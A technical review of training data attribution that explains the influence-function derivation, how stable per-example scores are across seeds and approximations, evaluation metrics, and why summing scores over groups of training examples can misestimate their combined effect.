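# Stability of per-example influence scores and how to aggregate them over groups of training data

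## What an influence score estimates

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that define it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Attribution can help identify which of those examples led to a striking answer. Statisticians long ago studied the same question in regression, mostly to find outliers that distorted a fitted line, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the field back to that work. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the statisticians' main tool, influence functions, into deep learning. Researchers have since applied it to language models with tens of billions of parameters.

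An influence score is a number that estimates the effect of one training example on one query. The query is the output, test question or set of questions being traced back to the training data. Scores for single examples may change a lot if training uses a different random seed or the calculation uses a different shortcut. Partly for that reason, researchers increasingly report scores for groups of examples, such as all the documents on one topic. Whether grouping helps depends on what the score measures.

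### The effect of leaving an example out

Suppose a developer trains a model on the full data and takes a measurement on the query, then deletes one example, retrains from scratch and measures again. The example's actual effect is the second measurement minus the first. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) defines a group's actual effect the same way, but with the whole group deleted at once.

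The developer usually measures a loss, which is low when the model gives the target output high probability and high when it does not. If deleting an example raises the query's loss, training on that example helped the query, and its score is positive in this report. "Helped" means only that training on the example lowered the loss. If the query is an insulting reply that a chatbot produced, an example with a positive score made that reply more likely.

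Papers use different sign conventions, so comparing scores between papers requires checking the sign. Koh and Liang score the effect of giving an example more weight, so examples with positive scores raise the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) interprets the sign the same way. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead give positive scores to helpful examples.

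Measuring actual effects takes one training run per example. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) uses a corpus of 365 million passages, so measuring the effect of each one would take 365 million pretraining runs, which is infeasible.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing training data without retraining, using gradients and a Hessian computed at the trained model. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, or how fast its gradient changes as the parameters change.

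Write θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and n for the number of examples. Training looks for the θ* that minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). At that minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ*) is zero. The derivation, which Koh and Liang give in full, runs as follows.

1. Give the example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Call the new optimum θ_ε.

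2. The slopes at the new optimum must also be zero: ∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0. For small ε the optimum has hardly moved. The first term started at zero and grows at the rate H, so it is roughly H(θ_ε − θ*). In the second term, the old optimum can stand in for the new one. Solving for the shift gives

   θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

3. Every example already carries weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

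4. Let f(θ) be the query's loss. By the chain rule, a small shift in the parameters changes f by the slopes of f times the shift:

   score(z) = (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ f(trained without z) − f(trained with z).

Without the middle factor, the inverse Hessian, the score would compare two gradients to measure whether a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Where the training loss curves sharply, the other examples constrain the parameters and z can move them only slightly, while in flat directions z can move them much further.

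Computing ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ once per query saves computation, because each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product. Some papers drop the factor 1/n, which changes the size of every score but not the ranking of examples.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. The formula works well when both assumptions hold. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression to images of handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one test image, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks meet neither assumption, which is one of several sources of error in their scores.

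### Scores add up

A group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' scores, because removing several examples replaces ∇L(z, θ*) in the formula with the sum of their gradients and leaves the Hessian and the query's gradient unchanged. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that the first-order approximation and the assumption of additivity are the same thing. After one pass over the training data to compute the scores, predicting the effect of any topic, source or date range only requires adding them.

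The same reasoning applies to the query. If the query is the total loss over fifty test questions, its gradient is the sum of the fifty questions' gradients, so an example's score for the set is the sum of its scores for the individual questions. Koh and colleagues note one exception, when the query is the loss on the removed examples themselves. The query then changes with the group, so each group needs its own calculation.

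Additivity is a property of the estimate. Actual effects need not share it, as a very small model is enough to show.

### An example with four numbers

For example, a model might consist of a single number θ, fitted by squared error to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best fit is the average, 4. The query here is the model's value itself, so the sign of the score shows only which way the value moves. For the 10, the gradient is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12 and the Hessian is 2. With n = 4, the formula gives −12 / (2 × 4) = −1.5 as the estimated effect of removing the 10. Refitting without the 10 gives the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2, so the actual effect is 2 − 4 = −2.

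| Removed | Refitted model | Actual effect | First-order estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 and 10 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

The estimates have the right sign but are all too small in magnitude. If the 10 has weight w, the fitted value is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). Its slope at full weight (w = 1) is 1.5, and the formula assumes that slope stays constant down to w = 0. The actual slope rises to 2.67 as w falls to 0, because the total weight in the denominator shrinks.

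In this model, the estimate always equals the actual effect times the fraction of data that remains, which is three quarters after removing one number and one half after removing two. The estimate would be nearly exact for one document out of a million, but a fifth too small for a topic that fills a fifth of the corpus. The actual effects of removing each number separately, −2 and +0.33, sum to −1.67, whereas removing both has an effect of −2.5. This difference is an example of interaction.

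Koh and colleagues analyse a more refined estimate, the one-step Newton approximation, which uses the Hessian of the data that remain after the removal. It is exact for squared error and gives −2 and −2.5 in this example. But each new group requires a new matrix inversion instead of a quick sum of per-example scores.

If the query is instead the squared error on a new observation of 5, a positive score means that the example helps. The full model predicts 4, so its error is 1. Without the 10, the model would predict 2 and the error would be 9, so the 10 helps, and its score is +3. The 3 has a score of −0.5 because the prediction would be closer to 5 without it.

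### The main families of methods

The exact Hessian of a large network is too big to store, let alone invert, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Influence methods differ mainly in how they avoid storing and inverting it.

- **Influence functions with an approximate Hessian.** Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scored training text for models of up to 52 billion parameters with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. They also add damping, a constant that keeps the matrix stable to invert.

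- **Gradient products over checkpoints.** TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, uses no Hessian. It takes the dot product of the training gradient and the query gradient at several saved stages of training, multiplies each by the learning rate and adds them up. The result estimates how much the example lowered the query's loss during training, which is a different question from what would happen without it.

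- **Projected gradients.** TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, compresses each gradient by random projection to some thousands of dimensions, where the matrix is small enough to invert, and averages over several trained models. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, also projects and corrects gradients, but then scales each one to unit length. Its scores are therefore similarities between −1 and 1. They serve for ranking, but a sum of them does not estimate a change in loss.

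- **Repeated retraining on subsets.** The approach of *Datamodels* (2022) is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear rule that predicts the query's result from which examples were present. The coefficients are the scores. Park and colleagues put the price of accurate coefficients at tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, and treat the method as a reference against which to judge cheaper ones.

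### The linear datamodelling score

The common measure for all of these is the linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. An evaluator draws many random training subsets of the same size and trains a model on each. For each subset, the evaluator measures the result for the query and predicts it by summing the relevant influence scores. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and measured results, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues sum the scores of the examples kept, but summing the scores of those left out gives the same correlation once the signs match, because the scores of the whole training set have a fixed total.

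Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists are ordered. It replaces each value with its rank within its list and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The result is 1 when the lists have the same order, around 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough. Evaluators often train more, because two runs on the same subset give different results and they average several runs, typically five. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) describe the score as a standard metric that is limited to small models because it takes so much compute. They derive corrections that reproduce the usual five-run result with two to five times fewer training runs.

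The linear datamodelling score measures only whether the estimates rank subsets correctly, so it can be high even when the estimates are the wrong size. Removing each of the six possible pairs from the earlier set of four numbers gives summed estimates of ±0.75, ±1 and ±1.25, and actual effects of ±1.5, ±2 and ±2.5, in the same order. The score is a perfect 1, although every estimate is half the actual effect. Such estimates can show which topic mattered most, but not how much the model would lose without it. The score is also computed on random subsets, and a topic is not a random subset of a corpus, so a high score may not carry over to topics.

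### Single examples or groups

Someone with a full set of scores still has to decide which unit to report. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists units from single tokens to entire training domains, but observes that the vast majority of the literature attributes behaviour to individual examples. Individual examples are the right unit for some jobs, such as cleaning a dataset, which calls for a ranked list of records. Garima and colleagues gave a tenth of an image dataset wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of the list.

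For language models, a list of the ten highest-scoring examples tends to be a poor summary of influence. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on typical outputs was spread over many training sequences rather than concentrated in a few. When Chang and colleagues read the top-scoring passages for factual questions, many did not contain the fact and instead reinforced the model's general expectations about names, common entities or the type of relation. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores for individual data points give little insight into the meaning behind a behaviour, and that a single test prompt tends to retrieve text that merely looks like the prompt.

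Often the decision is about a group of training examples from the start. A developer chooses whether to license a source or filter out a topic, and Koh and colleagues give the example of dividing credit among crowdworkers who each wrote part of a dataset. Adding up the per-example scores gives an estimate of the group's influence. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how reliable each score is and on how the errors combine when thousands of scores are added.

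## Testing whether single-example scores are stable

An influence score can differ from the actual effect for two unrelated reasons. First, training is random, so a different seed gives a different model, and the same training example may help one model and hurt the next. Second, the calculation is approximate, so a score can be wrong even for the model it was computed from. Averaging over many training runs removes the randomness but not the approximation error.

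Write s(z, r) for the score of example z on training run r, s̄(z) for its average over many runs, and a(z) for the actual effect averaged over many runs. Then

s(z, r) − a(z) = [s(z, r) − s̄(z)] + [s̄(z) − a(z)].

The left bracket is training noise. Averaging over 25 independent runs divides its typical size by five, so noise of 10 units falls to 2. The right bracket is approximation error, which averaging does not reduce, so an error of 3 units after one run is still 3 units after 25.

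A stability test measures the noise in the scores directly but gives only partial evidence about whether the approximation is accurate. If two reasonable settings of the method rank the same examples differently, at least one ranking is wrong, but rankings that agree may share the same error.

### Changing one thing at a time

The test starts from a fixed reference setup of one trained model, one set of queries, one set of candidate training examples and one configuration of the method. The practitioner scores every candidate for every query, then repeats the calculation with nothing changed. Many methods use random projections or random batches, so identical settings can give slightly different scores, and the repeat measures this variation. Each later rerun changes only one part of the reference setup.

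| Change | New training run? | What a large shift suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed for the initial parameters | Yes | Training noise |
| Order of the data | Yes | Training noise |
| Batch size | Yes | Training noise, or a real effect of the new training procedure |
| Damping | No | Approximation error |
| Hessian approximation | No | Approximation error |
| Checkpoint | No, if someone saved it | Unfinished training, or influence that really changed over time |
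| Query set | No | Scores that depend on which questions the practitioner chose |

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give a good template for the rows that need training. They varied the initial parameters while holding the data order fixed, and did the same in turn for data order and batch size. Four seeds gave them six pairs of models. For each pair, they compared the scores separately for each test example, then averaged the results. Comparing them separately matters because some test examples have larger scores overall, and pooling all of them into one correlation would count those differences as agreement.

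Hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a large language model four times. It is more realistic to run the seed and order tests on a smaller model or on the fine-tuning stage, though the results may not carry over. The tests in the last four rows need only gradients and saved checkpoints, so limited compute is not a good reason to omit them.

Small changes to the query can also change influence scores. In the influence formula, the query enters only through its own gradient. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) analyzes the effect of a small change δ to the query's input. The query gradient changes by ∇θ∇ₓL · δ, while everything on the training side stays the same. The paper shows for a simple network that this fragility grows with the dimension of the input. For a language model, the natural version of the test is to paraphrase the question and recompute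 the scores.

### Three measures, and what each one misses

Karthikeyan and Søgaard ran their comparison on two small image tasks. One used 1,000 training images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and the other used about 800 images of the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a similar dataset. The table gives their MNIST results. Each cell shows the Spearman correlation between two sets of scores, then the share of the top tenth of examples that the two sets have in common.

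| Method | New seed | New data order | New batch size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04, 19% | 0.05, 17% | 0.12, 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.01, 26% | 0.07, 33% | 0.01, 30% |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 0.83, 56% | 0.95, 79% | 0.94, 75% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66, 59% | 0.77, 82% | 0.70, 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87, 55% | 0.96, 71% | 0.95, 72% |

Rank correlation gives every example the same weight. Influence scores are often long-tailed, with most near zero and a few very large, so the correlation mostly reflects the order of examples that hardly matter. It can be high even when many of the top-ranked examples change. On the letters task, gradient cosine had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 across seeds, but only 35% of its top tenth stayed the same. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*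 (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) plots influence estimates against the results of retraining for two networks, both with an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.85. The estimates tracked the actual changes in loss for one network but deviated widely from them for the other.

Top-k overlap compares only the examples a reader would inspect. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth, so 26% for influence functions is above chance even though the rank correlation is close to zero. A set of examples whose scores are large in every run but flip sign between runs could produce this pattern. Overlap does not measure the order within the list or anything outside it, including the harmful examples at the bottom. It also depends on k, and an example that slips from rank 100 to rank 101 counts as lost, so reporting overlap at several values of k is useful. Papers also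 use different formulas. Two lists of 100 that share 50 examples have an overlap of 50%, but a Jaccard similarity (shared examples divided by all distinct examples) of 50/150, or 0.33.

The coefficient of variation is computed separately for each example, by dividing the standard deviation of its score across reruns by the absolute value of its mean score. Scores of 9, 10 and 11 have a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 0.1. Scores of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1 have the same standard deviation but a coefficient of 10. The coefficient therefore becomes very large when the mean is near zero, as it is for most examples in a long-tailed distribution, and a few such examples can dominate an average over the dataset. The coefficient suits examples whose scores have a clear sign, while the standard deviation alone is more informative for the rest.

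All three measure agreement, not accuracy. A method that ranked documents by length, whatever the query, would be perfectly stable. The difference matters in practice. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested how well each method found deliberately poisoned training examples, their most stable methods, including the two simple gradient comparisons in the table, did worst.

The top row of the table is the most troubling because leave-one-out retraining involves no approximation. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the same initial parameters with and without the example, yet the actual effects under one seed barely predicted the effects under another. A score that correctly described one of these models would therefore have failed to predict the effects in a model trained with a different seed. Their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate on an easy task, so removing one image probably changed very little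 relative to the noise. The effects might be more stable on a harder task.

Their remedy is to average each score over several model states, which they call expected influence. It made every method much more stable. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of mental tests, gives a rough idea of the cost. If scores from single runs have a Pearson correlation of r, averages over K independent runs correlate at about

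K r / (1 + (K − 1) r).

TracIn's Pearson correlation across seeds on the digits was 0.78, so averaging scores over two runs would raise it to about 0.88. For influence functions the correlation was 0.023, and reaching 0.8 would require averaging about 170 runs.

### Treating each training run as a draw

Averaging also assumes that the mean is what we need to know. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example would change that distribution.

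Suppose the query's loss is 1 in every run that includes an example, but without the example it is 0 in half the runs and 2 in the other half. Averaging over seeds would correctly give an effect of zero, but it would miss that the example keeps the loss the same from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define several kinds of influence: the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a toy regression problem, removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. A different point had the largest effect on the mean. They also found digit images with the same property, and retraining confirmed the predicted change in variance.

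Estimating these quantities by brute force would take many training runs for every example removed. Their procedure needs less computation because it trains several models on the full data only. For each run, it uses unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every training update, to compute how the final parameters respond to a small reduction in the example's weight. Shifting each model's result by its own predicted response predicts the result of training without the example, and the practitioner compares these predicted results with the original ones. On a small regression dataset about concrete, the predicted results were closer than the original ones to the results of models that were actually retrained.

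Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions that don't include a convex loss, that ordinary influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough. This helps explain why the formula can work on networks that violate the assumptions of its textbook derivation. But each run's shift is still a first-order estimate, so the predicted distribution can be in the wrong place however many runs it uses.

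*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same problem but summarizes influence differently. If removing one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing another raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, their mean effects are equal. However, a developer who will retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best would do better to remove the second.

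Panda and colleagues define influence through a hypothesis test. An observer sees a measurement from a trained model and guesses whether the training data included a given example. The example is more influential if this guess is easier. The paper expresses the difficulty as a number μ, meaning that the guess is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate detects the difference 26% of the time at μ = 1 and 91% at μ = 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the influence.

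Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm instead uses the updates within one run. At many steps, it compares the query's gradient with the gradient of a random batch that includes the example, and with the gradient of one that leaves it out. It estimates μ for a single step from these two sets of comparisons. A result from differential privacy then bounds the influence over k steps at √k times that value.

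When Panda and colleagues reshuffled the data for a small digit classifier, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn selected quite different examples from run to run, while f-INE was much more consistent. They measured consistency by the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of examples selected in different runs. They also applied f-INE to the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where it detected poisoned examples that steered the opinions the model expressed. This is some evidence that f-INE is useful as well as stable.

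f-INE takes its samples from one training path, so it infers the variation between runs instead of observing it, and a practitioner should still repeat it with a few seeds. Because μ measures an effect relative to the noise, an example with a tiny but reliable effect can have a larger μ than one that has a large effect in some runs. Anyone deciding what to delete therefore also needs the effect in its original units.

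### Early tests against retraining

Averaging would be enough if influence functions were right on average. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) gave the first broad reason to doubt that they are, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They compared scores with actual effects, which they measured by removing one example and continuing training from the finished model. Each run starts from the same parameters, which keeps most seed noise out of the comparison.

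Their smallest case was a network trained on the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. They could compute this network's Hessian exactly. They trained it for 60,000 steps, retrained for 7,500 steps after each removal, and measured the effect on the test flower with the highest loss. The Spearman correlation between scores and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations.

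On digit images, again for the highest-loss test image and with weight decay, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Even in the smallest network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlation also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues checked ordinary training images instead of the most influential ones. Weight decay did not always help. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it.

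Basu and colleagues ran their largest test on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs. For two test images, they retrained the model without each of the 50 highest-scoring examples and found that the scores had correlations below 0.15 with the actual changes in loss. They then trained for two more passes over the data without removing anything, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of any single photograph. The low correlations therefore can't be attributed to the scores alone, because the retraining results mostly measured the effect of extra training. They suggested measuring the influence of groups instead.

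Epifano and colleagues disputed part of this. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. They blamed the validation procedure. In a digit network, continued training made the test loss jump, which indicates the model had left the minimum around which the influence formula applies.

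This only partly rebuts Basu and colleagues. A non-significant result doesn't establish that size has no effect, and Epifano and colleagues also found low correlations for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The claim that influence functions predict retraining poorly in ordinary deep networks held up, although the claim that they get steadily worse with depth looks weak.

### Five gaps between retraining and a score

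In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why computed influence scores differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining. They built a series of procedures that starts with true leave-one-out retraining and ends with the computed score. Each procedure differs from the previous one in a single respect, so comparing their results isolates one source of error.

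1. **Non-convex loss.** A convex loss has one lowest point, and training reaches it from anywhere. A neural network has many solutions, and the one it reaches depends on where it started. Influence functions describe a small move away from the current solution, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts again from the initial parameters. Bae and colleagues call the difference the warm-start gap.

2. **Damping.** Adding a constant λ to the Hessian has the same effect as penalising distance from the current parameters. In a direction with curvature h, the formula divides by h + λ instead of h. With λ = 0.001, this hardly matters where h is 1, but where h is 0.0001 it shrinks the predicted movement elevenfold. Damping thus removes most of the influence that runs through flat directions. The resulting difference is the proximity gap.

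3. **Training that has not converged.** The formula assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero. Developers usually stop earlier, so further training without an example shows the effect of further training as well as the effect of the removal. This is what happened on ImageNet. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are the better tool here, since nobody asked about the extra training.

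4. **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from the current model, as in the four-number example. The error grows with the weight removed and with how sharply the response curves.

5. **Hessian approximation.** The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy solver error.

They removed 20 random training examples one at a time and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs at each link of the chain. The units depend on the task, so the numbers below can only be compared within a row.

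| Model and data | Non-convexity | Damping | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, digit images | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

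Bae and colleagues reused the initial parameters and, for the original length of training, the batch order, so the warm-start gap cannot come from a change of seed. In the neural networks, nearly all the discrepancy came from the first three columns, which reflect differences in the quantity being estimated. The last two columns are errors in estimating that quantity. They were small, though less negligible in the language model than in the image models.

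Hence their reply to Basu and colleagues: influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of something other than leave-one-out retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With θˢ for the parameters at the end of training and f(θ, x) for the network's output, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data. For the usual losses, this amounts to training on the model's own outputs instead of the original labels. The middle term raises the loss on example z, and the last keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The PBRF is therefore the trained model adjusted to fit z slightly worse, with as little other change as possible.

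The scores matched the PBRF far better than they matched retraining from scratch or continued training. For a small digit network, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss was 0.01 for retraining from scratch, 0.35 for continued training and 0.99 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. For LeNet, an older image network, the correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

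How reassuring this is depends on the purpose. Someone looking for mislabelled data needs to know which examples the current model is fitting, and the PBRF works well for this. Bae and colleagues showed that it finds mislabelled digits. A developer deciding whether to pay for a data source needs to know what a model trained without it would be like, so for that purpose the first three gaps are errors.

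The decomposition also changes how to read a damping test. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, more damping reduced solver and linearisation error but widened the proximity gap. Scores can therefore become more stable as damping rises because they estimate the effect of a data change with the parameters held closer to their trained values. A practitioner should report the range of damping values over which the ranking holds, rather than choosing the most stable value.

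Bae and colleagues offer a better way to check scores on a model that hasn't finished training, and it takes little extra compute. The practitioner continues training twice from the same point, once with all the data and once without the example, and takes the difference. The effect of the extra training largely cancels because it is present in both runs. This raised the Pearson correlation with the scores from 0.21 to 0.73 on digit images and from 0.44 to 0.92 on a dataset about energy use.

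Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, place more emphasis on training time. They note that Bae and colleagues rely on convexity, and prove that the formula can be valid near a stationary point without it, provided the Hessian is invertible. Numerical problems remain, however. In their image network, the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, which corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves downwards, was about −5. Typical regularisation was around 0.0001, far too small to compensate.

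They consider it a fundamental limit that two training runs that differ by one example drift apart. Their upper bound on the distance between the models grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Once the models are far enough apart, a linear estimate from one cannot describe the other. In their experiments with language and image models, the predictions became less accurate as training continued. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general.

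### Whether a better Hessian helps

The solver error in Bae and colleagues' table is small, but the error may not be as small in methods for large language models. Bae and colleagues used an iterative solver with thousands of steps, while methods for large language models replace the Hessian with a much simpler matrix, which can introduce a larger error. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) examined these simplifications separately in *Better Hessians Matter*.

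The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself, which removes negative eigenvalues. A block-diagonal version also ignores interactions between parameters in different layers, so the software can invert each layer's block separately. K-FAC also assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. This lets it build each layer's matrix from two small ones, but the resulting curvature is wrong in many directions. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each of them from the gradients, so it doesn't correct errors in the directions themselves.

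Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the depth, width and length of training. Better curvature approximations consistently gave better scores, even though other sources of error could have hidden the improvement. Most of the loss in quality came from the error in K-FAC's curvature estimate that EK-FAC corrects.

The result may not carry over to language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence methods on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (pieces of text). They found no clear benefit from the EK-FAC correction and used plain K-FAC, which saves a pass over the training data. But they also compressed the gradients, scaled the scores to similarities, and judged them by whether the top examples contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. A better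 Hessian could improve predicted changes in loss without changing which documents rank highest. The Hessian row of the stability test is therefore worth measuring separately on the model and task at hand, using a metric that matches the intended use.

### Errors along the training path

Methods that follow the whole training run don't need to assume that training has converged, but they must model each update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of these methods with a test that removes almost all training noise. They deleted an example from one update, at step t, and replayed the rest of the run with the same batches. The original and replayed models differed only because of the missing contribution and small differences in hardware arithmetic.

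For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, the estimated effect on the query's loss is

η_t ∇L(query, θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_k H_k)] ∇L(z, θ_t),

where η is the learning rate, θ_T is the final model and the product runs over the updates after step t. The bracket carries the effect of the missing contribution through the rest of training. TracIn has no such bracket and simply adds up gradient products, an omission that Schioppa and colleagues criticise because removing an example changes every later step.

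Most developers now train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update and carries momentum from earlier updates. Deng and colleagues found that using the SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW was the largest mismatch between the method and the training procedure. They derived a formula for AdamW and used Spearman correlation to compare both formulas with the replayed runs.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
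| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, digit images | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, digit images | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Averaging over seeds would not close the gap between the SGD and AdamW columns, because the SGD formula is wrong in every run. The AdamW formula is also far from perfect at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues traced nearly all the remaining error to linearisation, and found that this error grows with the learning rate and with the number of updates left after the example appears. Schioppa and colleagues' bound depends on the product of these two quantities. Hardware effects were small.

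They also derived a formula that estimates this error for each example using only the original training run. The estimates correlated with the true error at between 0.83 and 0.89, so a practitioner could use them to flag the least reliable scores. Many of those will be for examples the model saw early in training. If a developer trains on one topic first and another later, scores for the whole early topic will tend to be less accurate.

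## How training examples interact

Adding up the influence scores of all the training examples on a topic can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing them together, because the effect of removing one example depends on which others remain. This is true even if each score gives the exact effect of removing that one example, with no training noise or approximation error.

Two documents might both state the length of a river, so the model can learn it from either one. In another pair, one document might name a company's founder and the other give the founder's birthplace. The model needs both to answer a query about where the company's founder was born. The table gives the effect of each removal on the query's loss, which is 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 if it does not.

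| Pair | Remove one | Remove the other | Sum | Remove both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River: either document suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Founder: both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the river example, the sum misses the effect completely. In the founder example, each document gets full credit for the same answer, so the sum counts the loss of that answer twice.

Attribution methods differ in how they credit redundant training examples. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that influence functions split the credit evenly among them, so a hundred documents that teach something essential can each rank below one document that teaches something minor but unique. An idealised version of TracIn, which records how far the loss falls at each training step, tends to credit whichever of the redundant examples came first in training.

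The error changes direction when a developer adds data instead of removing it. A model that has seen neither river document learns the fact from either one, so the effects of adding each one alone sum to 2, but adding both has an effect of only 1. This is why some papers describe additive scores as double-counting duplicates, while others describe them as underestimating the effect of groups of similar examples.

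### Removing identical copies

Redundancy among real documents is usually partial, and a formula for identical copies shows how it builds up gradually. The formula uses leverage, a quantity from linear regression that measures how much the model's prediction for an example changes when that example's label changes by one unit. If X is the table of all inputs and x is one example's inputs, the example's leverage is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction.

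Koh and colleagues derived the formula for binary classifiers such as logistic regression, where the leverage also includes a factor for the curvature of the loss. For c identical copies, each with leverage h,

actual effect ≈ summed influence / (1 − c h).

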